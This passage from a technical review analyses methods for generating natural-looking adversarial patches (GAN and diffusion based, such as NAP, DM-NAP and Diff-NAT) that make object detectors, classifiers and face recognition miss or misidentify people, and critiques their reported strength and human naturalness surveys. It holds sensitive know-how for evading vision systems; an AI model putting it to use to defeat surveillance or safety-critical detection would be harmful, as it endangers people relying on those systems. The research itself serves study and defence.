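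The researchers considered the plain patches' aggressive texture too conspicuous, so they describe two alternative ways of making patches look natural. One trains a discriminator alongside the generator. The other leaves a latent diffusion model unchanged, adds the generator's output to the model's compressed representation of an ordinary image, and decodes the result into a patch, with a penalty on large changes. The results have only one row for naturalistic patches, which most likely come from the diffusion version because the abstract mentions only that one.

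| Patch | mAP on OSNet (attacked in training) | mAP on ResNet-50 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Plain adversarial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Naturalistic | 5% | 43% |

The naturalistic patch's effect, measured relative to the random patch, is 94% of the plain patch's against the network used in training but only 37% against the unseen network. Claudel and colleagues attribute this drop to the natural-image constraint, which they say limits the patch's use of adversarial features that transfer to other networks.

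That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. The plain patch drives mAP close to its minimum on both networks. With 750 people in the test data, even a random ranking would score well below 1%. The plain patch may therefore be stronger than it needs to be and able to lose some strength in transfer without a visible effect, while the naturalistic patch has no such margin. Stopping the plain patch's training when mAP on OSNet reached 5% and then testing it on ResNet-50 would show which explanation is right. If that patch also left mAP near 43%, the naturalistic patch's weaker transfer would be due to its lower strength, not its natural look. The two versions also differ in more than the loss, because the diffusion version generates its patches by a different method.

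Natural-looking patches can transfer to some extent when training covers several networks. Casper and colleagues optimised patches against an ensemble that included AlexNet, a vision transformer and two hardened ResNet-50s, with all the disguise terms switched on, and tested them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave the target class a mean confidence above 0.1, far more than real pictures of the target achieved. They did not repeat the experiment without the disguise terms, so it is unknown how much those terms reduced transfer.

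### Eyeglass frames and PS-GAN

Training a generator and a discriminator together is an older idea in this field. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues optimised the pixels of an eyeglass frame so that a face recognition system would miss the wearer or take them for someone else. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they later judged those frames too conspicuous and turned to a generator. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), their adversarial generative nets are trained on many pictures of real frames, with separate versions of the loss for evading recognition and for impersonation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the generated frames do not depend on one attacker's face.

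Training with a discriminator works unusually well for adversarial eyeglasses. People expect to see glasses on a face, so a pair that looks real will usually go unnoticed. Real frames also come in so many colours and patterns that the discriminator still leaves many designs available for the attack. A patch on a T-shirt has a similar advantage, but a patch on a traffic sign does not.

Attack rates for such accessories depend heavily on the test. Claudel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 97% for evasion and 75% for impersonation with the original optimised frames. In their own comparison of impersonation attacks, the same method scores 9.1% and their generator 26.7%. Neither figure measures the effect of the later discriminator.

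Kazoom and colleagues report that PS-GAN, the perceptual-sensitive GAN of Aishan Liu and colleagues (2019), reaches 95.0% on both ASR and target-class success, compared with 99.83% and 99.98% for their own method. No single victim model in their main results has both of the latter figures, so that row of the comparison seems to combine two models. They introduce PS-GAN as a method for visually coherent patches but mark its patches as not realistic. Casper and colleagues likewise do not count it among the attacks that disguise the patch as something else in their overview. Neither group gives a score that would show whether the patches look natural.

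### Whether these losses restore variety

A direct test of collapse would involve training a generator on the attack loss alone, showing that different latent vectors give nearly the same patch, adding a naturalness or classification loss, and measuring variety and attack strength again. None of the studies described here does all of this, though some come close to doing parts of it.

Gittings and colleagues took something like the first step in 2020. Their generator receives a random latent vector and a target class, and for 500 rounds they trained it with only the attack loss, against a fixed copy of the 2014 classifier VGG-19. About 80% of its attacks on the training pictures succeeded. Samples for different target classes look different, as expected, but the researchers, who wanted training material for a defence, report no measure of difference between patches for the same class. It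 is therefore unclear whether the latent vector has any effect within a class, since a generator that ignored it and made one patch for each of ten classes could reach the same 80%.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, fine-tuned BigGAN to produce a distribution of patches rather than one patch at a time. They wanted to help people find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. They made 100 patches per trojan, kept the ten with the lowest loss and did not measure how much these differed. Selecting patches this way can itself reduce variety, since the ten strongest may well be versions of one design.

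The clearest sign that an objective can reduce variety comes from a related task. In Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, one team, also searching for trojans, synthesised whole images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class. Maximising the class score, which is close to a targeted attack loss, tended to bring out the strongest natural features of the class and hide subtler ones. This tendency was still visible after the team changed the objective and added a diversity term. They thought that larger batches and careful tuning of the diversity weight would probably be necessary. Another team in the competition fine-tuned BigGAN to make patches, with a loss that kept them from resembling the target class, and set a new record for helping people recognise the triggers. That result shows the patches were informative, but the team did not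 test the generator without the extra loss.

The theory gives some reason to expect that a discriminator or randomly assigned classes would restore some variety. Gittings and colleagues' generator would be convenient for testing this.

### One weight gives one point

Most of these losses have a weight in the training objective. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020), for example, uses a single parameter κ to balance an attack term against a natural-look term. Each value of such a weight produces one combination of attack strength and naturalness, and the combinations across all values form a curve.

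In the simplified model from the theory section, the attack loss grows with the squared distance from the strongest patch and the consistency loss with the squared distance from the seed. If the strongest patch and the seed are one unit apart, the best compromise for a weight λ is as follows:

| Weight λ | Attack loss above its minimum | Squared distance from seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
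| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 removes 36% of the squared distance from the seed, with an attack loss of 0.04. Raising it from 1 to 4 removes less distance, with ten times the attack loss. A paper that reported only one value of λ could therefore make the effect of naturalness on the attack look negligible (at λ = 0.25) or ruinous (at λ = 4) for the same method.

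The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Suppose two generators give these invented results when their weights are tuned to reach the same share of patches that people accept as natural:

| Patches accepted as natural | ASR of generator X | ASR of generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% |

X is the better choice if naturalness hardly matters, and Y is better if it matters a great deal. Comparing X at its first setting with Y at its last would give X a 25-point advantage without showing that its patches look far worse. The comparison in *Seeing Isn't Believing* has this weakness because it reports one ASR per method and marks realism only as yes or no.

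Using the same loss weights doesn't make a comparison fair, because the effect of a weight depends on how the losses are scaled. A colour patch of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each differs from the seed by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance is 123, the plain distance is 11 and the mean squared difference is 0.01. Kazoom and colleagues use the squared distance in their formula and the plain distance in their training procedure, and they do not report the weights. Suppose the unchanged seed has an attack loss of 6.9, the value for a uniform guess among 1,000 classes. With the squared distance and a weight of 1, the best patch can't have a squared distance above 6.9, because the unchanged seed would then have a lower total loss. That allows a typical change of only about 6 brightness levels out of 255. With the mean squared difference, the same weight would hardly restrain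 the generator.

Changing the weight may also miss some of the best compromises. Suppose a generator can make three patches, whose attack loss and unnaturalness are 0 and 1 for the first, 0.6 and 0.6 for the second, and 1 and 0 for the third. No weight selects the second patch, because it beats the first only if λ is above 1.5 and the third only if λ is below 0.67. Minimising the attack loss while limiting unnaturalness to, say, 0.7 does select it. *BadPatch* (2024), which makes patches with a diffusion model, similarly varies a constraint ε. At several values of ε, it reports both ASR and a naturalness score, which is the similarity between the patch and a written description of the reference image, as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP. The score is only a proxy for human judgment, but reporting it alongside ASR shows how much attack strength is lost with each gain in resemblance.

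## Experiments with pretrained image generators

A frozen pretrained generator limits the search to images it can produce, whereas a naturalness loss only discourages unnatural patches. Hu, Kung and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, NAP, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021). They are a different group from the Hu and colleagues who made the clothing textures.

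Each search begins with a random latent vector z and repeats the training step described earlier, changing only z. Most of the tests use BigGAN, a 2019 GAN trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, with the class set to "dog". BigGAN turns 120 latent numbers into an image with 49,152 pixel values, so the search has far less freedom than pixel optimisation. Apart from a small smoothness penalty, the loss has no term for the patch's appearance.

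### The bound on the latent vector

BigGAN learned to generate images from latent vectors z whose entries are drawn from a standard normal distribution. It may not produce recognizable images from vectors very unlike these, and following the attack gradient can easily lead to such vectors. Hu, Kung and colleagues therefore clip each entry of z to [−τ, τ] after every optimization step. A higher τ allows every patch that a lower one does, so raising it can only strengthen the best available patch or leave it unchanged.

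Their usual value, τ = 50, is a very loose bound. The largest of 120 random entries is typically about 2.8. A random vector has a length of about √120, or 11, which is also the maximum length at τ = 1. At τ = 50 the maximum is 548. If the patches still look like dogs at this setting, the bound probably contributes little. The fixed class, or a search that stops close to its starting point, is a more likely reason.

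Hu, Kung and colleagues compared five patches with different largest latent entries and found that AP fell as the patches became less natural. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, in the supplement to *DAP* (2024), give figures for three bounds. They reran the BigGAN attack on YOLOv3 and also varied how many random changes the patch had to withstand during training. The table gives the detector's AP in per cent:

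| Random changes to the patch | τ = 1 | τ = 50 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.81 | 47.57 | 49.67 |
| Noise, contrast and brightness | 52.55 | 48.51 | 49.60 |
| The same, with rotation | 54.05 | 50.44 | 49.99 |
| The same, with rotation and creases | 55.16 | 52.07 | 51.76 |

Loosening the bound from 1 to 50 lowers AP by 3 to 5 points, and Guesmi and colleagues found the patches less natural at the looser settings. Loosening it further to 100 does not consistently lower AP more. In the first row, AP rises by 2.10 points. Every patch available at 50 is still available at 100, so either the search missed the better patches or the difference is due to chance.

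Chance could also account for much of the rest. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* reports three NAP searches against YOLOv4-tiny from different starting points, with a mean AP of 14.95% and a standard deviation of 4.44. The main paper reports 8.67% for this attack. The supplement indicates that the patch behind that figure was one of the three. If so, the other two must both have scored close to 18.1% to give that mean and standard deviation, and the published figure is the best of three. The starting point then mattered more here than the bound did in the test on YOLOv3.

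Another result suggests that the search is the weak part. The patch that NAP found while attacking YOLOv3-tiny lowers the full YOLOv3's AP to 28.81%, while the one it found while attacking YOLOv3 itself lowers it only to 34.93%. Both patches come from the same generator under the same bound, so the search against YOLOv3 missed a stronger patch that was available.

Hu, Kung and colleagues consider a trade-off between naturalness and strength inevitable. They argue that detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what a detector already ignores. This may explain why an ordinary picture of a dog has little effect on a detector. The argument is less useful for predicting how strong a patch can be while still looking like a dog, because a collection of photographs covers only a small part of what a generator can make.

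### Flowers that fool classifiers

Doan, Xue and colleagues, in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), used a frozen generator to attack classifiers. They trained a small GAN on 945 pictures of flowers, then searched its latent space for flowers that make a classifier return a chosen label, whatever else the image shows. They set no bound on the latent vector, but by their description the search takes only 20 steps of 0.01 from each random start, so no coordinate moves by more than 0.2. This is close to sampling many flowers, adjusting each one slightly and keeping those that work.

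Each patch was found using 100 pictures and then tested on all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Four flower patches, each with its own target label, succeeded on 94.14% to 95.13% of the pictures. The patches sat in a corner and covered 10% to 20% of the picture. The victim models were VGG-16, Inception-V3 and WideResNet50, which date from 2014 to 2016.

The presence of a flower alone does not explain this. In a control experiment, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 ordinary flowers onto 1,000 pictures, and the average error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.49%, even though they counted any wrong label as an error. The standard deviation between flowers was only 0.378 points, so probably none of the 256 came close to the error rate of the flowers found by the search.

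The same control helps interpret the transfer results, which also count any wrong label as an error. A flower found on WideResNet50 caused errors on 63% to 78% of pictures in five other classifiers. A flower found on SqueezeNet, a much less accurate network, caused errors on 36% of pictures in WideResNet50, little more than an ordinary flower causes.

Doan and colleagues also tested a version in which the generator isn't frozen, so the attack loss changes its weights. The resulting patches look somewhat less natural, but they reached almost 100% success while covering about 5% of the picture. Patches from the frozen generator had to cover more than 10% for a strong attack. The comparison is unusually direct because both versions start with the same generator.

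The second version is also a generator trained on the attack loss alone, so the theory permits collapse. Doan and colleagues say it produces multiple patches from different latent vectors, but they do not measure how much the patches differ. With the frozen generator, the short searches should preserve much of the variety of the random starts, unless flowers that attack strongly are confined to one region of the latent space. Doan and colleagues show five flowers that all make a face recognition network predict the same public figure, with success rates from 85.95% to 97.28%, but five selected examples can't show how varied a larger set would be.

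### Joint training, frozen generators and black squares

Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared frozen generators with joint training on YOLOv3. Their task was harder than NAP's in one respect, because a single patch at a fixed position had to hide objects around it as well as the object beneath it.

The joint training experiments used DCGAN, an early and fairly small GAN, with 1,385 pictures of flowers, and compared three update schedules on single photographs. When only the GAN's own loss updated the generator, the patches were distorted and did not affect nearby objects. Adding a second update from the detector's loss gave recognisable flowers, although the patch changed from a dandelion into a daisy during training, and the attack was weaker than with pixel optimisation. With a single update after both the discriminator and the patch had changed, the patch hid more objects but no longer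 looked like the flowers in the collection. The order of the updates can therefore shift the balance between strength and naturalness without a change in the loss weights.

The frozen generators had a different problem. DCGAN's patch grew darker as the search went on, and BigGAN's daisy turned completely black. Pavlitskaya and colleagues do not explain why, but a black square has an advantage under their loss because it covers whatever is behind it and its identical pixels make the smoothness penalty zero. They also do not describe a bound on the latent vector, although one could have kept the search away from inputs that produce black images.

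They tried two remedies. The first, which they call latent shift, blends the patch with random values in each round. It made DCGAN's patch resemble noise and weakened it, while BigGAN's flowers stayed visible on a black background. The second changes the patch's contrast and brightness at random and adds noise before pasting it. DCGAN's patch then remained a flower, though confidence in the nearby objects was slightly higher, and BigGAN's background looked like a field. This remedy may have helped because a patch that works only at one exact brightness scores badly when brightness varies at random.

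For the 45-photograph test mentioned earlier, they trained patches on 1,101 other photographs. The full results are:

| Patch | mAP (%) | AP for people (%) | AP for cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 | 7.9 |
| Black square | 4.2 | 55.2 | 3.1 |
| Conventional, optimised pixels | 3.4 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| NAP, daisy | 3.8 | 40.4 | 1.2 |
| Frozen BigGAN, latent shift | 3.8 | 41.8 | 0.3 |
| Frozen BigGAN, random changes, first patch | 4.4 | 39.3 | 0.4 |
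| Frozen BigGAN, random changes, second patch | 4.1 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
| Frozen DCGAN, random changes | 3.8 | 41.2 | 0.3 |
| DCGAN trained jointly | 3.9 | 46.0 | 0.3 |

The black square lowers mAP as much as the other patches do, so mAP can't be used to tell an adversarial patch from an ordinary obstruction. AP for people is more informative. The black square lowers it by 25.1 points and the conventional patch by 51.9, so covering part of the scene accounts for nearly half of the conventional patch's effect. Compared with the black square, the conventional patch lowers AP for people by a further 26.8 points, the frozen generators by 13.4 to 23.2, and joint training by 9.2.

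These figures seem to favour freezing the generator, but they are not conclusive. The two BigGAN patches with random changes differ by 7.3 points. The fairest comparison is between the two DCGAN patches, since BigGAN makes better images and its patches have four times the area. In that comparison, the frozen generator leads by only 4.8 points, on 45 photographs. NAP's patch is also hard to rank, because its search used other photographs and pasted the patch directly onto people.

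### More physical changes, weaker patches

In every column of Guesmi and colleagues' table, the attack weakens as the patch has to withstand more kinds of change. At τ = 50, AP rises from 47.57% with no changes to 52.07% with noise, rotation and creases. With StyleGAN, another pretrained generator, AP also rose, from 44.42% to 47.88%. They think the GAN's latent space is too limited to contain a patch that survives all the changes at once.

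Hu, Kung and colleagues had suggested the same in 2021 after a more severe test on YOLOv4-tiny. With rotation, shifting, creases, partial covering and blur all applied, AP was 63.37% for a patch trained without these changes and 60.44% for one trained with them. AP was 64.74% for a plain grey square with none of the changes applied. The combined changes therefore removed almost all of the patch's advantage over a grey square, and training with them restored little of it.

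Some weakening is unavoidable when one patch has to work under all the conditions, because its average loss can't be lower than the average for a set of patches that are each the best for one condition. The size of the latent space matters only if a generated patch weakens more than a patch with free pixels. Guesmi and colleagues do not optimise pixels directly under the same changes, so their table doesn't include this comparison.

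The table gives little other support for their explanation. If the latent space were too small, widening the permitted range should reduce the damage from the added changes, but the damage from the full set is 2.35 points at τ = 1, 4.50 at τ = 50 and 2.09 at τ = 100, with no clear trend. A poor search would also explain the weak results, and NAP's failure on YOLOv3 shows that its search can miss good patches that exist.

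Guesmi and colleagues' method, DAP, alters pixels without using a GAN and keeps the patch similar to a chosen natural image. In photographs of people holding printed patches, DAP succeeded against YOLOv3-tiny in 75% of cases without creases and 65% with them, while NAP succeeded in 30% and 20%. Creases lowered both methods' success rates by 10 points, which was a larger share of NAP's success. Guesmi and colleagues also report that several of their NAP searches never produced a realistic image, so the NAP patches they tested may not be the best the method can produce.

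The NAP patch was also less effective when its wearer turned. In the outdoor tests in NAP's supplement, YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer 50.5% of the time when the wearer faced the camera and 82.4% of the time when the wearer turned. No other patch was tested this way, so the results can't show how much of the loss of effectiveness comes from the generator.

### What the diffusion methods let vary

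An attack that uses a diffusion model can alter the starting noise, the text prompt that often guides the model, or a partly finished image. Published methods differ in which of these they alter.

*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* alters the distribution of the starting noise. Its diffusion model learned from about 5,000 pictures of cats. The attack adjusts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and each patch starts from Z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. In place of a hard bound, the loss includes the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. For a single latent number this is

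½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The paper prints μ where the standard formula has μ². This is presumably a misprint, because the loss could otherwise fall without limit as μ became more negative.

This term is meant to keep the patches realistic, but it also encourages diversity. It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the search can't shrink to a single latent vector. Apart from a constant, −½ log σ² is the negative entropy of the latent distribution, so the method rewards entropy, as the clothing-texture generator does, but in the latent space of a frozen model. Different random draws should give different cats, as long as the diffusion model turns differences in Z into visible differences.

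DM-NAP, the method in *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023), varies the patch itself. It first generates an image from a prompt such as "a high quality photo of a Pomeranian". In each step it adds noise to the current patch, removes the noise guided by the same prompt, pastes the result onto people and uses the detector's gradient to change the patch. The denoising in each step moves the patch back towards an ordinary picture.

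The amount of added noise controls the trade-off between image quality and attack strength. Lin and colleagues found that image quality was poor below about 30% of the full noise schedule. Above about 70%, the images looked good but hardly responded to the attack, because so little of the gradient got through. They used 40% to 60%. Unlike a tight bound in NAP, too much noise makes the optimisation itself fail, so a weak result at high noise does not mean that no strong natural patch exists.

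They also tested the prompt on YOLOv4-tiny, where AP was 8.45% with the prompt "dog" throughout and 8.21% when the prompt guided only the first image. The second patch lost its natural look, so the prompt appears to preserve naturalness with almost no loss of attack strength. However, each figure comes from one patch, and NAP's results varied far more than this between starting points. Changing the subject had larger effects on other detectors. On YOLOv4, AP was 24.47% with a patch of a princess, compared with 14.47% for the main patch.

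According to *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), AdvLogo (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt fixed and searches over latent variables. Yan and colleagues tested AdvLogo on the same photographs of pedestrians, and AP was 45.13% with its patch for YOLOv3 and 78.17% with its patch for YOLOv4-tiny. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a generated picture that no attack had altered lowered YOLOv4-tiny's AP further, to 63.84%. This suggests that something went wrong when Yan and colleagues reran AdvLogo, so their figures are a poor basis for judging it. In BadPatch, the constraint ε described earlier serves the same purpose as NAP's τ.

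### Diffusion models and collapse

Lin and colleagues write that diffusion models let them make patches "without suffering from serious mode collapse problems". The claim is reasonable for ordinary image generation, where GANs can lose whole kinds of image during training. But DM-NAP and NAP both freeze the generator, so the attack can't stop either model's output from varying with its latent vector. If BigGAN produces varied dogs before the attack, it can still do so afterwards. Whether the searches return varied patches remains to be shown.

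As the theory section noted, a varied generator doesn't guarantee varied patches. Suppose that every search step moves the latent vector 1% of the remaining distance towards the same strong solution. After 200 steps, two searches from different random starts keep only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of their original difference, however varied the generator's random samples are. If there are several strong solutions, different starts may lead to different ones, but how often this happens has to be measured.

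The GAN experiments give a little evidence both for and against different searches converging on the same patch. BigGAN can make images of a thousand classes, yet Pavlitskaya and colleagues' search turned its daisy into a black square, much as it darkened DCGAN's flowers. The search was moving towards nearly the same patch with two quite different generators. But the three NAP searches, with APs of about 8.7%, 18.1% and 18.1%, can't all have ended at the same patch, although the two with similar scores may or may not have.

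Lin and colleagues support their claim with a row of pictures that look more diverse than patches from earlier methods. The pictures include dogs, cats, cars and a princess, but the researchers chose these subjects in their prompts. Hu, Kung and colleagues varied NAP's subjects in the same way, changing BigGAN's class to make a bulbul, a penguin and a peacock. Lin and colleagues report no diversity score for patches made with one prompt.

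A fair test would discard the weak patches from repeated searches, then compare the Vendi score of the remaining patches with that of an equal number of unaltered images from the same prompt. Running the same test with BigGAN would show whether diffusion has an advantage.

### Searching over the prompt

Yan and colleagues argue that a fixed subject limits earlier methods. A diffusion model receives a prompt as a series of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Diff-NAT begins with a prompt for a high-quality image of a dog. The attack then alternates between changing the vector for "dog" and changing the starting noise. The patch can turn from a dog into a bird, or into something that no single word describes.

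On YOLOv3, Diff-NAT reaches an AP of 22.87%, against 28.51% for DM-NAP in the same comparison. Yan and colleagues also switched off parts of the method and tried other fixed prompts:

| What the attack changes | Starting prompt | Image size in pixels | AP on YOLOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class word and noise | Dog | 256 × 256 | 22.87 |
| Class word only | Dog | 256 × 256 | 32.97 |
| Noise only | Dog | 256 × 256 | 56.53 |
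| Noise only | Dog | 512 × 512 | 24.24 |
| Noise only | Astronaut riding a horse | 512 × 512 | 25.35 |
| Noise only | Cat on a windowsill | 512 × 512 | 53.88 |
| Noise only | Field of sunflowers | 512 × 512 | 60.11 |

Searching over the class word lowers AP by 33.66 points at the smaller size. Keeping the word "dog" and doubling the image's height and width lowers it by 32.29 points, or 96% as much. Yan and colleagues attribute the effect of size to their image model, Stable Diffusion, which works better at 512 × 512. The larger image also gives the attack four times as many latent values to adjust, which could be part of the reason. They do not report results for the full method at the larger size, so it is unclear whether searching over the class word would lower AP further there.

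DM-NAP is another reason to doubt that the fixed subject is the main obstacle. Its prompt is also fixed, yet YOLOv3's AP against its patches is about half that against patches from Diff-NAT's fixed-prompt version at 256 × 256. Diff-NAT's fixed-prompt version is an unusually weak baseline, which makes the gain from searching over the class word look large.

The prompt still matters a great deal. At the larger size, the four fixed prompts give APs from 24.24% to 60.11%, and an attacker could not easily have guessed that an astronaut on a horse would work and a cat would not. Searching over the class word may be most useful when the first prompt is bad, but all the runs with this search begin with a dog, the best of the four. The ablation also has only one result per setting and includes pictures but no naturalness scores, so it can't show whether the stronger patches look less natural.

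Letting the attack choose the subject could reduce diversity. Three patches requested as a dog, a car and a cat will differ at least in subject, but if the attack can change the subject, all three searches could move towards the one that fools the detector best. Diff-NAT has no term that compares patches with one another, so any variety would have to come from the searches ending in different local minima.

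### Strength against conventional patches and newer detectors

The next table puts the generated patches beside the conventional patch by Thys and colleagues on the same test photographs. Each generated patch targets the detector in its row, and its AP comes from the method's own paper. The conventional patch had only YOLOv2 as its target, and Hu, Kung and colleagues measured its effect on all six detectors. All figures are AP in per cent:

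| Detector | Grey square | Conventional patch for YOLOv2 | NAP | DM-NAP | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 2.13 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 4.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 22.51 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 22.87 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 8.74 | 10.02 | 8.31 | 5.63 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 12.89 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 13.71 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 3.25 | 8.67 | 8.45 | 9.64 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 39.41 | 42.47 | 37.81 | 31.99 |

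The generated patches are far stronger than a grey square, and the newer methods have narrowed the gap to the conventional patch. But the conventional patch beats NAP on every detector, including the five it wasn't optimised for. Diff-NAT clearly beats the conventional patch only on YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN. A conventional patch optimised separately for each detector would probably do better, so the table understates how much attack strength is lost by restricting patches to natural images. Yan and colleagues leave the conventional patch out of their main comparison, which makes this loss hard to see there.

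Small differences in this table mean little. Yan and colleagues list NAP and DM-NAP at 23.70% and 23.15% on YOLOv4-tiny, but the original papers report 8.67% and 8.45%. Their other figures for NAP match the original, so they probably remeasured the YOLOv4-tiny column under different conditions. Patch size also matters a lot. When Hu, Kung and colleagues reduced the patch's scale relative to the person from 0.2 to 0.15, AP on YOLOv4-tiny rose from 17.27% to 36.82%, which is more than the difference between most of these methods.

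The detectors in the table date from 2015 to 2020, although Diff-NAT appeared in 2026. Lin and colleagues also attacked YOLOv5s (a small version of the 2020 detector), Deformable DETR (a transformer from 2021) and YOLOv7-tiny (a small version of a 2022 detector). DM-NAP patches made for these detectors left APs of 33.26%, 22.04% and 25.32%, compared with 34.00%, 34.46% and 20.81% for the old conventional patch made for YOLOv2. A natural-looking patch can therefore work against a transformer. It clearly beat the conventional patch there, although the conventional patch had never targeted a transformer. The conventional patch was stronger on YOLOv7-tiny.

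The evidence on the full YOLOv7 comes from photographs of printed patches. Guesmi and colleagues report that DAP succeeded in 52% of cases and NAP in 18%. They do not say whether they made a new NAP patch for YOLOv7, so NAP's lower figure may partly reflect poor transfer from an older detector.

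## Human surveys and automatic scores of naturalness

Researchers who call a patch natural may mean that it looks like a real picture, that it suits the place where it appears, or that a passer-by would not notice it. A patch can have one of these properties and lack another. The daisy on a stop sign, mentioned earlier, looks real but out of place. A felt-tip scribble does not look like a photograph, yet drivers often see scribbles on signs and ignore them. Only the last of the three meanings concerns stealth, but most surveys test whether the patch looks real, by showing it on its own to people who know they are supposed to judge it.

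Researchers often claim that an attack looks natural or stealthy without testing it. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 physical attacks, including painted cars and eyeglasses as well as patches. Twenty of the papers presented their attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 had no experiment to support this. In only five did the researchers survey people. Their methods varied widely, and they often didn't compare the attack with natural images.

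### Votes on patches shown alone

Hu, Kung and colleagues ran two surveys for NAP, their search over a pretrained GAN, with a separate group of 24 people for each. One group saw three NAP patches and 12 older ones in random order and voted for every patch that looked natural. The other group saw six NAP patches and six real pictures. The paper gives the shares below for individual images, and the vote counts and 95% confidence intervals follow from them:

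| Image | Shown with | Votes out of 24 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional patch by Thys and colleagues | Other patches | 2 | 8.3% | 2% to 26% |
| Patch from a 2020 method by Wu and colleagues | Other patches | 12 | 50.0% | 31% to 69% |
| NAP patch | Other patches | 16 | 66.7% | 47% to 82% |
| Another NAP patch | Other patches | 18 | 75.0% | 55% to 88% |
| Real photograph of a dog | Real pictures and NAP patches | 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |
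| NAP patch | Real pictures and NAP patches | 15 | 62.5% | 43% to 79% |

People clearly preferred the NAP patches to the one by Thys and colleagues. The two NAP patches beat the 2020 patch by only four and six votes, which is surprising because the 2020 patch comes from one of the older methods that Hu, Kung and colleagues criticise for garish colours and strange patterns. The same people judged all three patches, so comparing each person's votes might show a clearer difference than these wide intervals do.

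Nine of the 24 people rejected the NAP patch when they saw it beside real pictures. Hu, Kung and colleagues attribute this to the limited quality of GANs at the time, but the attack may also have damaged the picture. Including unaltered BigGAN pictures of dogs in the survey would have distinguished between these two causes.

In the earlier comparison of five patches with different largest latent entries, ten people ranked the patches by naturalness. Each setting had only one patch. A ranking also does not show how natural any patch looked, so even the one in last place might have passed for an ordinary picture.

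Yan and colleagues used a relative vote to evaluate the naturalness of patches from Diff-NAT, the 2026 method that searches over both the prompt and the starting noise. They showed 45 people 16 patches, six from Diff-NAT and ten from seven earlier methods, and each person chose the four that looked most natural. Random choices would give each patch about 11 votes on average, or 25% of participants. The patches received 34, 17, 17, 16, 15, 14, 14, 13, 12, 11, 8, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes.

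The winner, a Diff-NAT patch made to attack YOLOv3, was chosen by 75.56% of participants (95% interval 61% to 86%), which chance cannot explain. The next nine patches are close together, and their order could easily change with another 45 people. Participants preferred the Diff-NAT patches to the rivals in this survey. All six finished in the top nine, so together they must have received at least 102 of the 180 votes, or 57%, compared with 37.5% for six patches under random voting.

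The winning patch's 75.56% is the share of people who chose it as one of their four patches, not the share who found it natural. Everyone had to choose exactly four, even if all 16 looked fake. If all 45 people ranked the patches in the same order, the top four would each score 100% and the rest 0%, even if the fifth was almost as good as the fourth. Adding four real photographs that everyone preferred would then reduce the scores of all 16 patches to 0%. If the rivals were squares of random noise, even a mediocre patch would score close to 100%.

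The winner is also the best of six Diff-NAT patches. At least one of the others received no more than 14 votes, or 31%, so naturalness varied widely within the method. The 75.56% here can't be compared with the 62.5% for the NAP patch shown beside real pictures, because the two surveys used different voting rules.

### Ratings of attacks in their setting

Li and colleagues tested attacks in their intended setting, on cars in a street, using 2,688 pictures made in the driving simulator CARLA. The pictures show seven versions of a car (unaltered, with harmless decorative paint, and with each of five attacks) in 384 combinations of background, lighting, viewing angle and distance. Each of 126 people from a university campus looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They rated the naturalness of each picture from 1 to 5, and at least ten people rated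 every picture.

The unaltered car averaged 3.93 out of 5 and the most natural attack 2.77. Even an ordinary car scored well below 5, so 2.77 is less poor than it looks, but it is still more than a point below the unaltered car's score. These attacks were on vehicles and predate the diffusion methods, so the gap may be different for a recent patch on a T-shirt.

Three of the attacks hide their pattern in a natural picture, and the choice of picture affected the ratings. Replacing a bird, a cartoon character or a smiling face with a cat raised naturalness by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04% respectively. Li and colleagues suspect that people care how the picture relates to the vehicle, and report a further survey that supports this. If they are right, a realistic picture will not necessarily look natural on a car.

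Viewing conditions mattered even more, changing naturalness by up to 34.73%. For instance, ratings were higher when the car was farther away, probably because the pattern was harder to see, in which case the ratings partly measure visibility. Across all pictures, UPC, the attack with the bird, was rated more natural than AdvCam, the one with the cartoon character, but the order reversed at a distance of 10 metres or from certain angles. A survey that shows each attack in a single photograph could therefore rank them wrongly.

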